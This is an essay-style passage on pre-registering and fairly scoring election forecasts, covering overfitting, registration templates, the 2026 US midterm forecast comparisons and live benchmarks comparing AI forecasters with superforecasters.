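A coin-toss example from Patrick Maher suggests that it matters whether a prediction was made before the result was known. One person watches 99 tosses, recites the results and predicts that the next toss will be heads. Another person writes down predictions for all 100 tosses in advance and gets the first 99 right. Most people would trust only the second person about the last toss. The chance of guessing 99 tosses correctly is so small that this person probably has a reliable method, even if nobody knows what it is.

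### Prediction as evidence against overfitting

Hitchcock and Sober (2004) suggest in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting* that fitting known data is a bad method only when it has no protection against overfitting. Their explanation covers both the urn and the coins.

Christopher Hitchcock and Elliott Sober compare two imaginary scientists. Penny Predictor builds a theory from part of the data and then predicts the rest accurately. Annie Accommodator sees all the data first and builds a theory that fits them, so she may have fitted chance patterns along with the real one. Penny could not have done this with data she hadn't seen. Her success also suggests that she didn't overfit the data she started with, because an overfitted theory would probably have predicted badly.

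Invented figures can illustrate how strong this evidence is. Suppose half of all published election models are sound and half are overfitted, and that sound models come within 2 points of the next result 60% of the time, compared with 30% for overfitted ones. After one forecast within 2 points, the odds that a model is sound rise from 1:1 to 2:1, a probability of 67%. After three such forecasts in independent elections, the odds are 8:1, or 89%. A close fit to past elections wouldn't raise the odds, because overfitted models fit the past at least as well as sound ones do.

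On this account, the date of a forecast matters only as evidence of how the modeller built the model, which readers usually cannot see. Philosophers call this position weak predictivism.

### When the date adds nothing

The argument fails when readers can check for overfitting directly. Hitchcock and Sober use a formula by the statistician Hirotugu Akaike, which estimates how well a type of model will predict new data:

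score = log(probability of the past data under the best-fitting version) − number of adjustable parameters

A higher score is better. Each extra variable in a regression adds one parameter, so it has to raise the log probability by more than 1 to be worth including. In the invented country, the growth rule's squared misses on the six training elections add up to 14, so an extra variable would have to reduce that total to about 10. If readers can calculate this score for both Penny's theory and Annie's, it doesn't matter who saw which data first.

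The date also adds no evidence when both people propose the same theory. In the case of the two modellers with one equation, the three successful forecasts are evidence for the equation, so they support it equally whoever uses it now.

Registering a forecast in advance makes no difference when the method leaves no room for choice. Douglas and Magnus, in *State of the field*, discuss an example from Hitchcock and Sober in which Marsha measures her desk, reads 150 on the tape and concludes that the desk is between 149 and 151 centimetres wide. Nobody thinks she should have guessed the width first. The election rule "same party as last time" is similar because it has no numbers to adjust, so testing it on the 2016 election today is as good as having registered it in 2015, provided that nobody picked the rule because it did well in 2016.

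Published election models seldom meet these conditions. Douglas and Magnus point out that Akaike's formula rests on assumptions that cannot be tested with the formula. One problem is sample size. In the invented country, the five-variable rule fits six elections perfectly. If the modeller also estimates the typical error from those elections, the formula gives this useless rule an infinitely high score.

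A second problem is deciding what counts as an adjustable parameter. A modeller can try many values for a number, write the best one into the equation and present it as fixed. Campbell chose half credit for economic growth on theoretical grounds, but his equation would look the same if he had found the figure by trying many values. Readers may not be able to tell how many choices a modeller made, but they can check whether the forecast came before the vote.

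### Why elections suit advance tests

Douglas and Magnus also describe a scientist who secretly collects evidence, changes a theory to fit it and then publicly "predicts" it. Registration can rule this out for an election, because no one can see votes before people cast them, but not for a laboratory experiment, where the experimenter decides when to collect the data.

Registering an analysis of a past election gives much weaker protection. In *The 2008 election*, Lei, Gelman and Ghitza (2016) planned to repeat an earlier study of income and voting using two 2008 surveys they had not yet analysed. They wrote the programs first and arranged to publish a dated plan before running them. But they had already opened the files to see how the surveys coded the answers, and they admitted that nothing had stopped them from trying out analyses in secret, so readers had to trust that they hadn't.

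Lei and colleagues add that researchers know some data too well for registration to be meaningful. Their example is the record of economic growth under each party's presidents, which "can never again be virgin territory". Fundamentals models draw on much the same record, so only future elections can give them a new test.

Elections also have practical advantages for testing forecasts. In many countries the law sets the date, which gives forecasters a deadline they can't move. An official body publishes the result, so critics can score the forecast themselves. If local and regional votes are included, there is an election somewhere almost every week, so a researcher who says that social media can predict elections in general can test that claim soon. A model of American presidential elections can be tested only on those elections, which are held every four years.

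Some governments can call an early election, courts can annul a result, and the first published count may differ from the certified one. A good registration covers these possibilities.

### What to register

Hofman and colleagues designed a two-phase registration template for predictive models in general. Before fitting any model, researchers state the question, what they will predict, the inputs, the training and test data, any filtering, the measure of success and the baselines. After choosing a model, but before testing it, they record the method and its settings, say whether they have already seen the test data, and list any changes to the original plan.

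Filing the first part early makes it harder to redefine the task after researchers learn which version the model does well on, and filing the second part before the test makes it harder to change the model after a bad score. Researchers may still change their plans between the two phases, as long as they say so.

For an election, the procedure could go like this:

1. State the question and the exact outcome, such as a party's share of all valid votes. "The election result" is too vague, as the dispute over Lichtman's Keys showed.
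2. Name the official source of the result and the date on which to read it.
3. List the inputs and a closing date, after which no new poll or economic figure may enter the model. Say what happens if a figure is late.
4. Freeze the code and the data, run the model and record the forecast.
5. Choose the baselines and, where possible, record their forecasts on the same day.
6. Choose one main score. Any other scores are secondary.
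7. Write rules for a withdrawn candidate, a party that splits, a postponed vote and a recount.
8. Deposit everything with a third party that records the date.
9. List all other forecasts by the same team for the same election, and promise to report every score.

Steps 1 to 3 and 5 to 7 belong in the first phase, before the modeller sees the model's prediction. A rule written in the spring of 2024 could have specified whose approval rating Enns and colleagues would use if the candidate changed.

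Researchers can make the deposit through the Open Science Framework or AsPredicted, two services that put a date on research plans. Hofman and colleagues suggest that saving the forms in a code repository could also work. But the date on a saved version may come from the forecaster's own computer, so a copy should go to a service the forecaster doesn't control. A team that wants to keep its code private can publish a hash, a short string of characters calculated from a file. Changing the file changes the hash, so the team can later prove that the code is the same.

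### A filled-in example

Suppose the invented country will hold its thirteenth election on 14 March 2027. The modeller still has the growth rule and files this registration:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Question | How accurately does the growth rule predict the vote? |
| Outcome | The governing party's percentage of the two-party vote |
| Official source | The electoral commission's certified result, read on 14 April 2027 |
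| Input | Economic growth in 2026, as first published: 2.5% |
| Closing date | 26 February 2027 |
| Past data | Elections 1–6 to fit the rule, 7–9 to choose it, 10–12 to test it |
| Test data already seen? | No, the vote has not taken place |
| Forecast | 47 + 2 × 2.5 = 52% |
| Chance of winning | 70% |
| Baselines | 51%, the training average; 49.5%, the average of the last five polls on 26 February |
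| Main score | Size of the miss, in percentage points |
| Secondary score | Brier score |
| Candidate withdraws | The forecast stands, because the rule uses only the party |
| Vote postponed | The forecast stands for up to 90 days; after that it is void, and the team reports it as void |
| A party splits or merges | The forecast is void, and the team reports it as void |
| Recount | The team uses the certified result on 14 April, even if a court case continues |
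| Deposit | Public registry, open to readers from 26 February |
| Other forecasts | None; the team will publish the score by 14 May, whatever it is |

The 70% comes from the rule's average miss of 3.0 points in its earlier test. If misses follow a bell curve, that average corresponds to a standard deviation of about 3.8 points. A forecast of 52% is 2 points above the winning line, or about half a standard deviation.

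Suppose the governing party wins with 50.6%. The growth rule then does worse than both baselines on the main score, missing by 1.4 points, compared with 1.1 for the polls and 0.4 for the constant guess of 51%.

Without the registration, the modeller could have described the result as a success. The growth rule picked the right winner when the polls pointed to the wrong one, and its Brier score of 0.09 is well below the 0.25 that a constant 50% forecast scores. Both statements are true and belong in the report, but the modeller had chosen the size of the miss as the main score before knowing which measure would look best.

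### Six researchers try the template

Hofman and colleagues watched six doctoral students in machine learning use their template in separate 90-minute sessions. The students had to predict depression in teenagers from a survey of American school students, with 12 possible outcomes and 24 possible predictors. Before each session, the student got a version of the data with the outcomes shuffled, so they could see how often people gave each answer but not which behaviours went with depression.

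Some students found it hard to commit to a plan. The researchers had to remind several of them to choose one before they started training. One wanted to register two versions of the task, one predicting a category and the other a number. Three had trouble saying how they would fill in missing answers. One of these three registered the average and later decided that the most common answer would be better, but kept the average because it was registered.

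The researchers then asked what each student would do if the test score came out lower than expected. Three said they would follow the plan. The other three described steps that reused the test data, such as shrinking the model or trying other settings and testing again, even though they had just been through a procedure meant to prevent this.

Five of the six saw benefits in registration, and four said it would discourage people from choosing outcomes or measures after seeing the results. Two wanted to update a registration later, which would defeat its purpose. Another pointed out that a determined researcher could register a plan and then depart from it without anyone noticing.

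Six volunteers from one university can't show how common these habits are, and there was no comparison group without the template. But the sessions suggest that some trained researchers need to be told the reason for the rule as well as given the form. An election forecaster has one advantage over these students, because there is only one final result and the forecast's date shows whether it was made before that result.

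### The 2018 US midterms

Researchers can still make choices after they publish a dated forecast. In *Forecasting elections using compartmental models of infection*, Volkening, Linder and colleagues (2020) adapted a model of infectious disease so that supporters of each party "infect" undecided voters in their own state and in others. They posted forecasts for the 2018 Senate and governors' races on 5 November, the day before the vote.

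When they checked their work after the rush, they found several mistakes. They had copied a Rhode Island poll wrongly, left out the only Washington poll, and entered 37% instead of 42% for the Republican in a poll on the Maine governor's race. They had also matched some demographic data to the wrong states. To finish in time, they had run the final Senate forecast with fewer simulations and a coarser fit than usual.

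Volkening and colleagues corrected the errors and ran the model again, and it predicted the same winner in every state. The accuracy figures in their paper appear to come from the corrected run. Fixing a mistyped poll is reasonable, but the model should be judged by its original forecast, because the result could not have influenced it. The paper lists the errors and reprints the original forecasts, so readers can compare the two versions.

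They had also left some scoring decisions open. The model combined the safe Republican states into one block and the safe Democratic states into another, which gave them three ways to calculate the average error in the winning margin:

| Treatment of safe states | Governors: infection model | Governors: FiveThirtyEight | Senate: infection model | Senate: FiveThirtyEight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left out | 4.1 | 3.1 | 4.6 | 3.7 |
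| Counted as two blocks | 3.8 | 3.0 | 4.3 | 3.7 |
| Counted one by one | 5.5 | 3.5 | 6.5 | 4.1 |

(All figures are in percentage points.)

FiveThirtyEight did better each time, but its lead in the Senate races ranged from 0.6 to 2.4 points. The order could change with a different score, such as log loss, which penalises confident mistakes heavily when scoring probabilities and is better when lower. In the governors' races, FiveThirtyEight had a log loss of 0.548 and the infection model 0.589 when safe states were left out, but the infection model led when every state was counted, with 0.215 against FiveThirtyEight's 0.221.

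Races without a forecast cause a similar problem. In a backtest on the 2012 governors' races, the infection model predicted nine out of nine correctly, while Sabato's Crystal Ball, a well-known forecasting newsletter, got seven of the same nine. But the model made no forecast for two other races, which had no polls, and the newsletter predicted both correctly. If a skipped race counts as a miss, each forecaster got nine out of eleven. Volkening and colleagues reported both ways of counting, but registering one before the vote would have settled which to use.

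### Predictions about Mexico's vote count

The data needed to score a forecast may also change. Hernández-Saldaña (2012), in *Results on "Three predictions for July 2012 Federal Elections in Mexico"*, tested predictions that he had posted before the election. They concerned patterns in the count instead of the winner:

- Counting errors, such as a mismatch between the number of voters and the number of ballots, would follow the same kind of pattern as in 2000 and 2006.
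- The vote share of the Institutional Revolutionary Party (PRI) would start rising faster once about 70% of polling-station records had arrived. The party does well in poor areas whose records tend to come in late.
- The number of PRI votes per polling station would follow a smooth curve of a particular family.

The public data were enough to check both predictions about the PRI but not the one about counting errors, because officials no longer published the necessary figures during the count. Hernández-Saldaña later obtained them on request and reported that this prediction had come true as well. If the officials had refused, it would have remained unscored. A registration should therefore specify a second source, or what happens if the data never appear.

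The predictions were also too vague to be clearly proved wrong. He didn't say how much faster the PRI's share had to rise, how close to 70% the change had to come, or how well the curve had to fit. After the vote, the curve did not fit polling stations with few PRI votes, so he used a different formula for that part and counted the prediction as fulfilled. The prediction covered the presidency and both chambers of Congress, but he tested it in the paper only for the presidency. The predictions did succeed to some extent, since the patterns resemble those of earlier elections, but a critic could have scored the same data differently.

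### Forty-four amendments

A study of electricity prices shows how a careful registration can lose much of its value before the test begins. In *Large Language Models for Forecasting of Electricity Price Spikes*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) asked whether a language model that reads official market notices could help predict sudden price rises in Australia. They froze their plan on 13 October 2026, but had made 44 dated amendments by the time they froze the final version on 18 October.

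Many of these 44 changes fixed programming errors or filled in missing details, and recording them was better than hiding them. But many were also made after results on earlier data were known. The most important one added a hypothesis about forecasts made 24 hours ahead, after the language model had looked promising at that range. To find out what the researchers decided in advance, a reader has to go through all the changes.

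Lin and colleagues had planned to test the models on future prices, but to meet a deadline they used the period from 15 August to 17 October instead. The last of that period's five price spikes was on 12 October, so all five were public before the first freeze. The researchers state that they read no prices from the test period until the plan was final. They kept the plan and its hash on their own machines, so no outsider can confirm the dates.

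The result gives no reason to suspect the researchers of cheating. The language model's features had improved the 24-hour Brier score by 1.65% on the earlier data, but by only 0.37% in the final test, with a range from −9.7% to +1.4%. The researchers called that result inconclusive. They had expected 20 to 34 spikes.

Before registering a forecast, a team can rehearse the whole procedure on an old election, from downloading the polls to printing the score. This should expose most programming errors and missing rules. If the team misses the deadline, it should register for the next election instead of testing its model on one that is already over.

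### Many registrations, one announcement

The easiest way to cheat is to register many forecasts and publicise only the best one. Registries let researchers keep a record private until they choose to release it. Suppose a forecaster privately registers eight forecasts for three close two-candidate races, one for each possible combination of winners. One of the eight must name all three winners correctly. After the vote, the forecaster can release that one with its genuine date and keep the others hidden, even though getting it right took no skill.

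The same trick works for vote shares. Someone who makes eleven private forecasts, at 45%, 46% and so on up to 55%, will have one within half a point of any result in that range.

This is selection inflation again, and a timestamp does not prevent it. Douglas and Magnus describe an objection by the philosopher Eric Barnes to the example of the person who predicts coin tosses. If enough other people are also predicting tosses, that person's success looks more like winning a lottery than having a method. The crowd would have to be impossibly large for someone to get 99 tosses right by luck, but not for someone to get the handful of elections in a typical track record right.

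To fix this, forecasters should make the number of their forecasts public before the vote. They should open the registration to readers at once, list every version and say which one is the main forecast. An organiser can also do this for a whole field, as the 2024 special issue's editors did. Private registration can protect an unpublished idea from rivals, but it doesn't prove a track record unless the forecaster later opens every file, and readers can't check whether that has happened.

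Forecasters can also exaggerate their skill in less obvious ways. They can register forecasts only for safe seats, wait until the last polls have made the result almost clear, or leave a bad result unpublished. Baselines from the same date deal with the first two problems. One remedy for unpublished results is a registered report, in which a journal accepts an article before the researchers have any results. Lei and colleagues planned to publish this way, leaving the results section blank until the journal had accepted the rest. This is slower than filing a form because journals need to find qualified reviewers for each plan.

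Hofman and colleagues warn that registration doesn't make a study good. A team can register a useless measure of success or a badly chosen set of elections. Careful researchers may also be more likely to register, so registered forecasts could be more reliable even if registration itself changed nothing. And a registration is of little use unless someone compares it with the published paper, because the forecaster may have changed the method without saying so.

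## What live election forecasting has found

In *Improving election prediction internationally*, Kennedy, Wojcik and Lazer (2017) tested their models on past elections and then on elections that had not yet taken place. The project grew out of an argument in the magazine Foreign Policy, which they recount in an article that Almendron reposted as *What are the Socialist Party's chances of winning in France?* Michael Ward and Nils Metternich thought someone could build a reliable global model of presidential elections, and Jay Ulfelder doubted it. Good results on past elections would not have settled the disagreement, and the team also took part in two live experiments.

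### More than 500 elections in 86 countries

France has held too few presidential elections to fit a model to them alone. Kennedy and his co-authors therefore pooled direct elections of national leaders from 86 countries since 1945. They kept only elections that the government could have lost, meaning that opposition was legal, the law allowed more than one party and the ballot listed more than one candidate. This gave them more than 500 elections, compared with 16 for a typical fundamentals model.

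Quartz's *Polling is still the best predictor of election results* describes a model that estimates the chance that the party in office will win. Its inputs include whether the incumbent is running, how long the party has governed, how democratic the country is, recent economic growth, foreign aid and relations with the United States. It also uses polls where they are available. The article reports that the model was right about 80% of the time on past elections.

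The Latin American forecasts, submitted two weeks ahead, covered elections in 2013 and 2014. The other experiment covered elections around the world. *Study*, an article from Lazer's university, Northeastern, reports both scores. It also reports that a model using only up-to-date polls was 86.3% accurate in a test on 96 elections.

| Live experiment | Correct winners | Accuracy | 95% range for true accuracy | Expected from polls alone, at 86.3% |
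|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latin America | 10 of 11 | 91% | 62–98% | 9.5 of 11 |
| Worldwide | 29 of 36 | 81% | 65–90% | 31 of 36 |

Both live scores were at least as high as the 80% from the backtest, whereas the American fundamentals models made larger errors when they had to predict the next election. Having 30 times as many elections leaves much less room for overfitting, and late polls also help. But the ranges are wide enough that a model that is truly right 70% of the time could easily have produced both scores.

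The polls-only model is a hard baseline to beat, and the live forecasts did about as well as it would have been expected to. The comparison is rough because the two were not tested on the same 96 elections. A fairer test would have compared each live forecast with a polls-only forecast recorded on the same day for the same election.

The live forecasts did better than the team's model would probably have done without polls. Quartz reports that in one test the model was about 65% accurate without polls and 80% accurate with them. A method that is right 65% of the time would get at least 10 out of 11 forecasts right only about 6% of the time, and at least 29 out of 36 about 3% of the time. The rule "the incumbent party wins" would probably not have done much better than 65%, since the model without polls could already use information about who was in office. Northeastern University reports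 that sitting leaders had an advantage, but new candidates from the same party did not inherit it.

The team made other dated forecasts. Kennedy told Medrano, in *"Political Polls are Trash." Science*, that in September 2016 they presented a forecast of a 7-point win for Hillary Clinton at a political science conference. She won the popular vote by about 2 points and lost the presidency. "So we were right, but we were wrong," Kennedy said. Because their models predict vote shares in every country to make elections comparable, it is fair to count the forecast as correct about the winner, with an error of about 5 points in the margin. Early in 2017 they gave the French Socialists a 21% chance of winning the first round and expected them to lose by about 12 points. The Socialist candidate finished almost 18 points behind the leader.

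A live forecast is also easier to make if it comes late. *Forecasting elections with agent-based modeling* describes forecasts of two 2020 elections, made by simulating individual voters. For Taiwan's general election, the researchers released their results at 10 am on 9 January, two days before the vote. They say they had the results about two months earlier but held them back to avoid influencing voters. Readers can confirm only the January date, by which time a forecaster could have seen nearly all the campaign's polling. Publishing a hash of the file in November would have proved that the forecast existed then without revealing it.

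### The 2026 midterms

The Democrats won both houses of Congress on 3 November 2026. Two days later, G. Elliott Morris, who runs the forecasting site FiftyPlusOne, published a comparison of the final probabilities from his own model, other forecasters and two prediction markets, Polymarket and Kalshi. People in these markets trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, so a contract's price is a rough estimate of the event's probability.

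The polling company Focaldata was not in the comparison. It published its own probabilities on election day in Focaldata's *US midterm elections 2026* (2026).

| Forecaster | Democrats win House (%) | Brier score | Democrats win Senate (%) | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Focaldata | 99 | 0.0001 | 67 | 0.109 |
| FiftyPlusOne | 98 | 0.0003 | 79 | 0.043 |
| Silver Bulletin (Nate Silver) | 96 | 0.0016 | 82 | 0.032 |
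| Polymarket | 94.5 | 0.003 | 76 | 0.056 |
| Kalshi | 94 | 0.004 | 75.5 | 0.060 |
| The Economist | 93 | 0.005 | about 50 | 0.13–0.23 |
| Split Ticket | 92 | 0.006 | – | – |
| VoteHub | 89 | 0.012 | – | 0.13–0.23 |
| Decision Desk HQ | 84 | 0.026 | – | 0.13–0.23 |

(Focaldata's scores follow from its probabilities. Morris gives only a range for the last three Senate scores.)

Sorting the House column by accuracy gives the same order as sorting it by confidence in a Democratic win, because the score for an event that happens, (1 − p)², falls as the stated probability p rises. A forecaster who had said in January that Democrats were certain to win the House would have scored a perfect 0 and beaten everyone in the table.

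Over many elections, exaggerating doesn't pay. If the true chance of an event is q, the average score of a forecaster who says p is

average Brier score = q × (1 − p)² + (1 − q) × p²

The average squared error is lowest when the forecast probability equals the true one. Suppose the Democrats' true chance was 90%. A forecaster who says 90% has an average error of 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.81 = 0.09, while one who says 100% has an average error of 0.10. The forecaster who exaggerates does worse on average but still scores better in nine elections out of ten.

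The House result therefore gives almost no reason to prefer FiftyPlusOne's 98% to Kalshi's 94%. A Democratic win was only 1.04 times as likely under the higher figure (98/94). A reader who thought the two probabilities equally credible before the vote should now favour FiftyPlusOne's by 51 to 49. Morris acknowledges that very small differences in modelling could have put any of these forecasters first, but in his headline he ranks FiftyPlusOne "first among forecasters" in the House.

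He also writes, mistakenly, that perfectly calibrated forecasts would score 0. A score of 0 requires being certain and right every time. Forecasts are calibrated if, for example, events given an 80% chance happen 80% of the time, and those forecasts have an average Brier score of 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16.

Democrats had won the House in nine of the ten midterms held under Republican presidents since 1954. A baseline forecast that used only this record, and so gave Democrats a 90% chance of winning, would have scored 0.010 and beaten two of the professional forecasters.

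### Ninety-five days and one result

Morris reports that FiftyPlusOne's House and Senate probabilities beat Kalshi's on all 95 days from 1 August to the election. They beat Polymarket's on all 95 days in the Senate and 93 in the House. These counts overstate the evidence, because every day's forecast for a chamber is scored against the same result. The Democrats won both chambers, so whichever forecaster gave them the higher chance scored better each day, and the counts mostly show that FiftyPlusOne was consistently more optimistic about them. If the Republicans had kept both chambers, the same forecasts would have lost on nearly all of those days.

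Daily scores also require forecasts published each day. The chart in Call the Map's *House forecast* (2026) starts on 1 August, but the site reconstructed the values up to 5 October with its current model, and clearly labels them as such. Scoring the whole line would combine a backtest that had two months of hindsight about the polls with a real forecast covering less than four weeks.

The number of seats is a more informative target than the winner, because a forecast can miss it in either direction. Focaldata gave the Democrats the highest chance of winning the House, with a 90% range of 225 to 251 seats. Call the Map gave them an 83% chance on 31 October, with an 80% range of 212 to 261. Both sites expected about 236 seats. Morris puts the result at 255 to 260, which is above Focaldata's range but within Call the Map's. Focaldata therefore looks better on the winner and worse on the number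 of seats, though Call the Map's range was wide enough to include a Republican majority.

### Several winners, several measures

Within three days of the vote, several parties could point to a measure on which they had done best:

- FiftyPlusOne had the best House score in Morris's comparison. Silver Bulletin had the best Senate score, and came first when Morris combined six measures of accuracy.
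- Superforecasters are people chosen for their strong records in forecasting tournaments. They beat Polymarket on 16 Senate races, according to Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026).
- Prediction markets did better than late polls at naming the winners of several key races, as Williams (2026), in *Prediction markets vs. polls*, reported the morning after.
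- The New York Times found that markets did no better than forecasts for most of the race but better near the end, in a passage quoted in Political Wire's *How Accurate Were the Prediction Markets?* (2026).

All four statements can be true because they compare different forecasters on different races at different dates. Each comparison appeared after the result was known. Good Judgment sells its superforecasters' predictions and FiftyPlusOne sells access to its data, so both had commercial reasons to publish a favourable comparison.

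The Times analysis scored forecasts of individual races over the last 90 days of the campaign, and the ranking depended on which dates were counted, as it did in the German Twitter study. Morris (2026), in *The New York Times finds FiftyPlusOne was the most accurate forecaster*, emphasised the whole period, when his model came first. He accepted that the markets were more accurate on individual races in the final days, but argued that forecasts matter most early in the autumn, when campaigns decide where to spend money. That is a reasonable view, but a trader could just as reasonably choose the last week, and nobody had agreed on the dates beforehand.

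Good Judgment's comparison has the advantage of covering 16 outcomes instead of one. On the day before the vote, the superforecasters' average Brier score was 0.086, compared with 0.101 for Polymarket. Good Judgment calculated these scores as if the Democrat, Mary Peltola, had won in Alaska, where counting was unfinished. It also gave the scores for a Republican win there (0.108 and 0.130), so the superforecasters did better than Polymarket whoever won.

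But the lead of 0.015 comes from a few races with something in common.

| State | Superforecasters' chance for the Democrat (%) | Polymarket's (%) | Contribution to the lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iowa | 52 | 43 | 0.006 |
| South Carolina | 30 | 26 | 0.004 |
| Ohio | 85 | 74 | 0.003 |
| Michigan | 84 | 75 | 0.002 |
| Kansas | 55 | 53 | 0.001 |

The Democrat won in all five states, and the superforecasters had given the Democrat the higher chance each time. These five races account for the whole lead, and the other eleven roughly cancel out. The superforecasters may have judged each state better, or they may have been a little more optimistic about Democrats everywhere in a year when Democrats did well everywhere. It isn't possible to tell which from sixteen races held on the same day.

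The choice of elections matters as well as the choice of races. Political Wire's *Prediction Markets Keep Whiffing On Elections* (2026) quotes a Wall Street Journal report, published three days before the midterms, of big surprises in that year's elections in Brazil, Serbia and Wisconsin. Scoring the markets only on the midterms would leave these out.

Forecasters who score their own models sometimes report unflattering results. Call the Map ran a prediction game in which readers entered their own forecasts, and it scored its model as one of the entries. Its *Prediction game results* reports that the model called 442 of 473 races correctly, or 93%, which would have looked excellent on its own. But 31 of the 54 readers' entries earned more points than the model, and the average of all the readers' predicted margins also beat it.

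### Yardsticks set on election day

In *US midterms 2026*, Stephen Fisher, who writes on the site Elections Etc, set out what would count as a good result before anyone knew the outcome (Fisher, 2026). He published it on election day because, he noted, a disappointing result can lead some people to blame the polls and others to blame the party.

One writer argued that a Democratic win in the House would be "an achievement but not a remarkable one", given the record in midterms under Republican presidents. The Democrats had won 233 seats in 2006 and 235 in 2018, and forecasts pointed to a similar number or more, so he thought they should be disappointed with fewer. He also allowed for new district boundaries, citing a Washington Post estimate that winning all the most competitive districts would have given the Democrats 235 seats on the 2024 map but only 223 on the current one. He concluded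 that readers should judge the party more on its share of the vote, where about 54% of the two-party vote would match 2018.

By that standard, 255 to 260 seats was a very good result, about 20 more than in 2018 on a less favourable map. Fisher could not have chosen the comparison with 2018 to make the result look impressive, because polls were still open when he published it. He set standards for judging the Democrats, but forecasters could also set them in advance for their own predictions. If forecasters had spent an hour on 2 November writing an article that announced "we will rank everyone by Brier score on these 35 Senate races, using the probabilities published at noon tomorrow", the rankings published on 5 November would have been much more convincing.

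### Live benchmarks for AI forecasters

Live benchmarks for language models ask only about events that have not happened yet, so a model can't remember the answers.

ForecastBench, made by the Forecasting Research Institute, uses two kinds of questions, according to Epoch AI. Some come from prediction platforms such as Metaculus and Polymarket. A program generates the others from databases of conflicts, economic statistics and share prices, such as whether a figure will rise. ForecastBench collects new questions and results every night. It compares models' forecasts with those of superforecasters and members of the public. Elections are only a small part of what these questions can cover, so a high score is stronger evidence of general forecasting ability than of skill at predicting elections.

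FutureX likewise keeps adding questions about unresolved events. The drawback, according to *OracleProto* (Ma, Ruan and colleagues, 2026), is that each question works only once. Developers can't test a new model on last year's questions, because the answers are now public. If the new model scores higher than an older one, the new questions may have been easier, or the web may have contained more useful pages.

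Ma and colleagues tried to make old questions reusable with OracleProto, which is still a backtest but a much more careful one than most. They gave a model only questions resolved after its stated cutoff, limited its web searches to pages from before the result, and had another model remove pages that contained later information. Their audit found leakage in 1.37% of the remaining search results, a large improvement on ordinary date-limited searches. But a model could see up to 20 results per question, and if the leaks were spread evenly, about a quarter of the attempts that used all 20 would include at least one.

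### Where AI forecasters stand against people

In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute announced that AI models had probably caught up with superforecasters (*AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*). It reported a p-value of 0.41 for Cassi AI's system, meaning that if the system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance would produce a gap at least as large in the same direction 41% of the time. The p-values for two xAI systems were 0.16 and 0.15. The institute described the results as more consistent with parity than with AI being ahead.

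Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the human scores in this comparison come from a single round of questions that superforecasters answered in 2024, while AI developers have kept submitting better systems. The institute uses a statistical extrapolation to compare scores on different questions, and Good Judgment argues that the extrapolation gets less reliable every month. The objection is sound, although Good Judgment has an interest in defending superforecasters. The institute planned a new human round for autumn 2026.

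Another problem is that models may copy market prices. ForecastBench gives some models the current market price along with the question. Its managers found that the forecasts of OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices and matched them exactly on 26 of 122 questions, according to a passage quoted in Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*.

The fair baseline for those questions is therefore the market price. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, tested every forecaster on ForecastBench against it. Of those with enough resolved market questions, 442 had done worse than the price they were given. None of the 527 forecasters on the benchmark had clearly beaten it after Dominus corrected for the number of tests. Without that correction, about 26 would pass a one-sided test at the 5% level by luck even if all 527 were exactly as good as the price. Cassi's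 system and the median superforecaster came closest to clearly beating it.

Metaculus runs a more direct contest, called FutureEval, in which bots and professional forecasters answer the same new questions in the same season. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), published on 1 December, gives the latest standing, and *AI forecasting in 2026* lists the ranges for the earlier seasons. A score of 0 means the bots and the professionals did equally well.

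| Season | Bot team's score against professionals | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | – |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.5 to 6.0 |

(The last range follows from the reported p-value of 0.935.)

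The bots have nearly closed a large gap with the professionals in about a year. In summer 2026 the difference between the two groups was not statistically significant, although either could have been about 6 points better. Professionals still took the top four individual places and six of the top ten, down from nine of the top ten in spring.

The bot team in these figures is made up of the ten best bots. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08. Picking the ten best inflates the team's score unless the organisers choose them on different questions from the ones used to score them. However, results from open tournaments are consistent with the team results. De Neufville (2026) reported in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that AI agents held five of the top ten places in the Metaculus Cup in August 2026. He works with an AI forecasting company, but a year earlier he had written that language models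 could not compete with the best human forecasters.

### AI forecasts of the midterms

The forecasters in these contests can search for news, polls and prices. Language models have also been used to simulate voters, and these simulations did less well on the 2026 midterms.

Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* reports the clearest test. Morris, Benjamin Leff and Peter Enns created 1,000 simulated voters in each of 14 states with competitive Senate races. They matched these voters to the 2024 results and to recent figures on party support, then had OpenAI's GPT-6-sol estimate how each one would vote. They froze the forecasts five weeks before the election and compared them with polling averages from the day of the freeze.

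| 14 Senate races | Simulated voters | Polling averages |
|---|---|---|
| Root-mean-square miss in the margin (points) | 8.3 | 6.4 |
| Average lean towards Republicans (points) | 5.7 | 3.8 |
| Correct winners | 9 | 10 |

The polls did better on all three measures, though they called only one more winner correctly. Much of the difference comes from the lean. The squared miss is the squared lean plus the squared scatter around it, so the scatter is 6.0 points for the simulated voters and 5.1 for the polls. A lean shared by all the states could change in another year, so this result is weaker evidence than 14 independent races would be. The scores also use preliminary returns from 5 November.

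Verasight sells surveys of real people, so it had an interest in this outcome, but its baseline was fair and it tested the simulated voters on results the model could not have learned. The simulated voters got the direction of most differences between groups of voters right but made the differences too small. Their largest errors were for young people, independents and people who had not voted in 2024.

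Simulated voters leaned the other way in *Polling Without People* (Jonaitis, Corcoran and colleagues, 2026), which gave them biographies, memories of major events and, in some cases, recent news. In one weekly round of questions about the House election, the Democrats led by 18.7 points among these voters, against 8.7 in the polling average. For comparison, the Democrats won the House vote by 8.6 points in 2018. The added detail had moved the estimate towards the Democrats, the direction the polls suggested, but much too far. Jonaitis and colleagues describe a persistent leftward bias.

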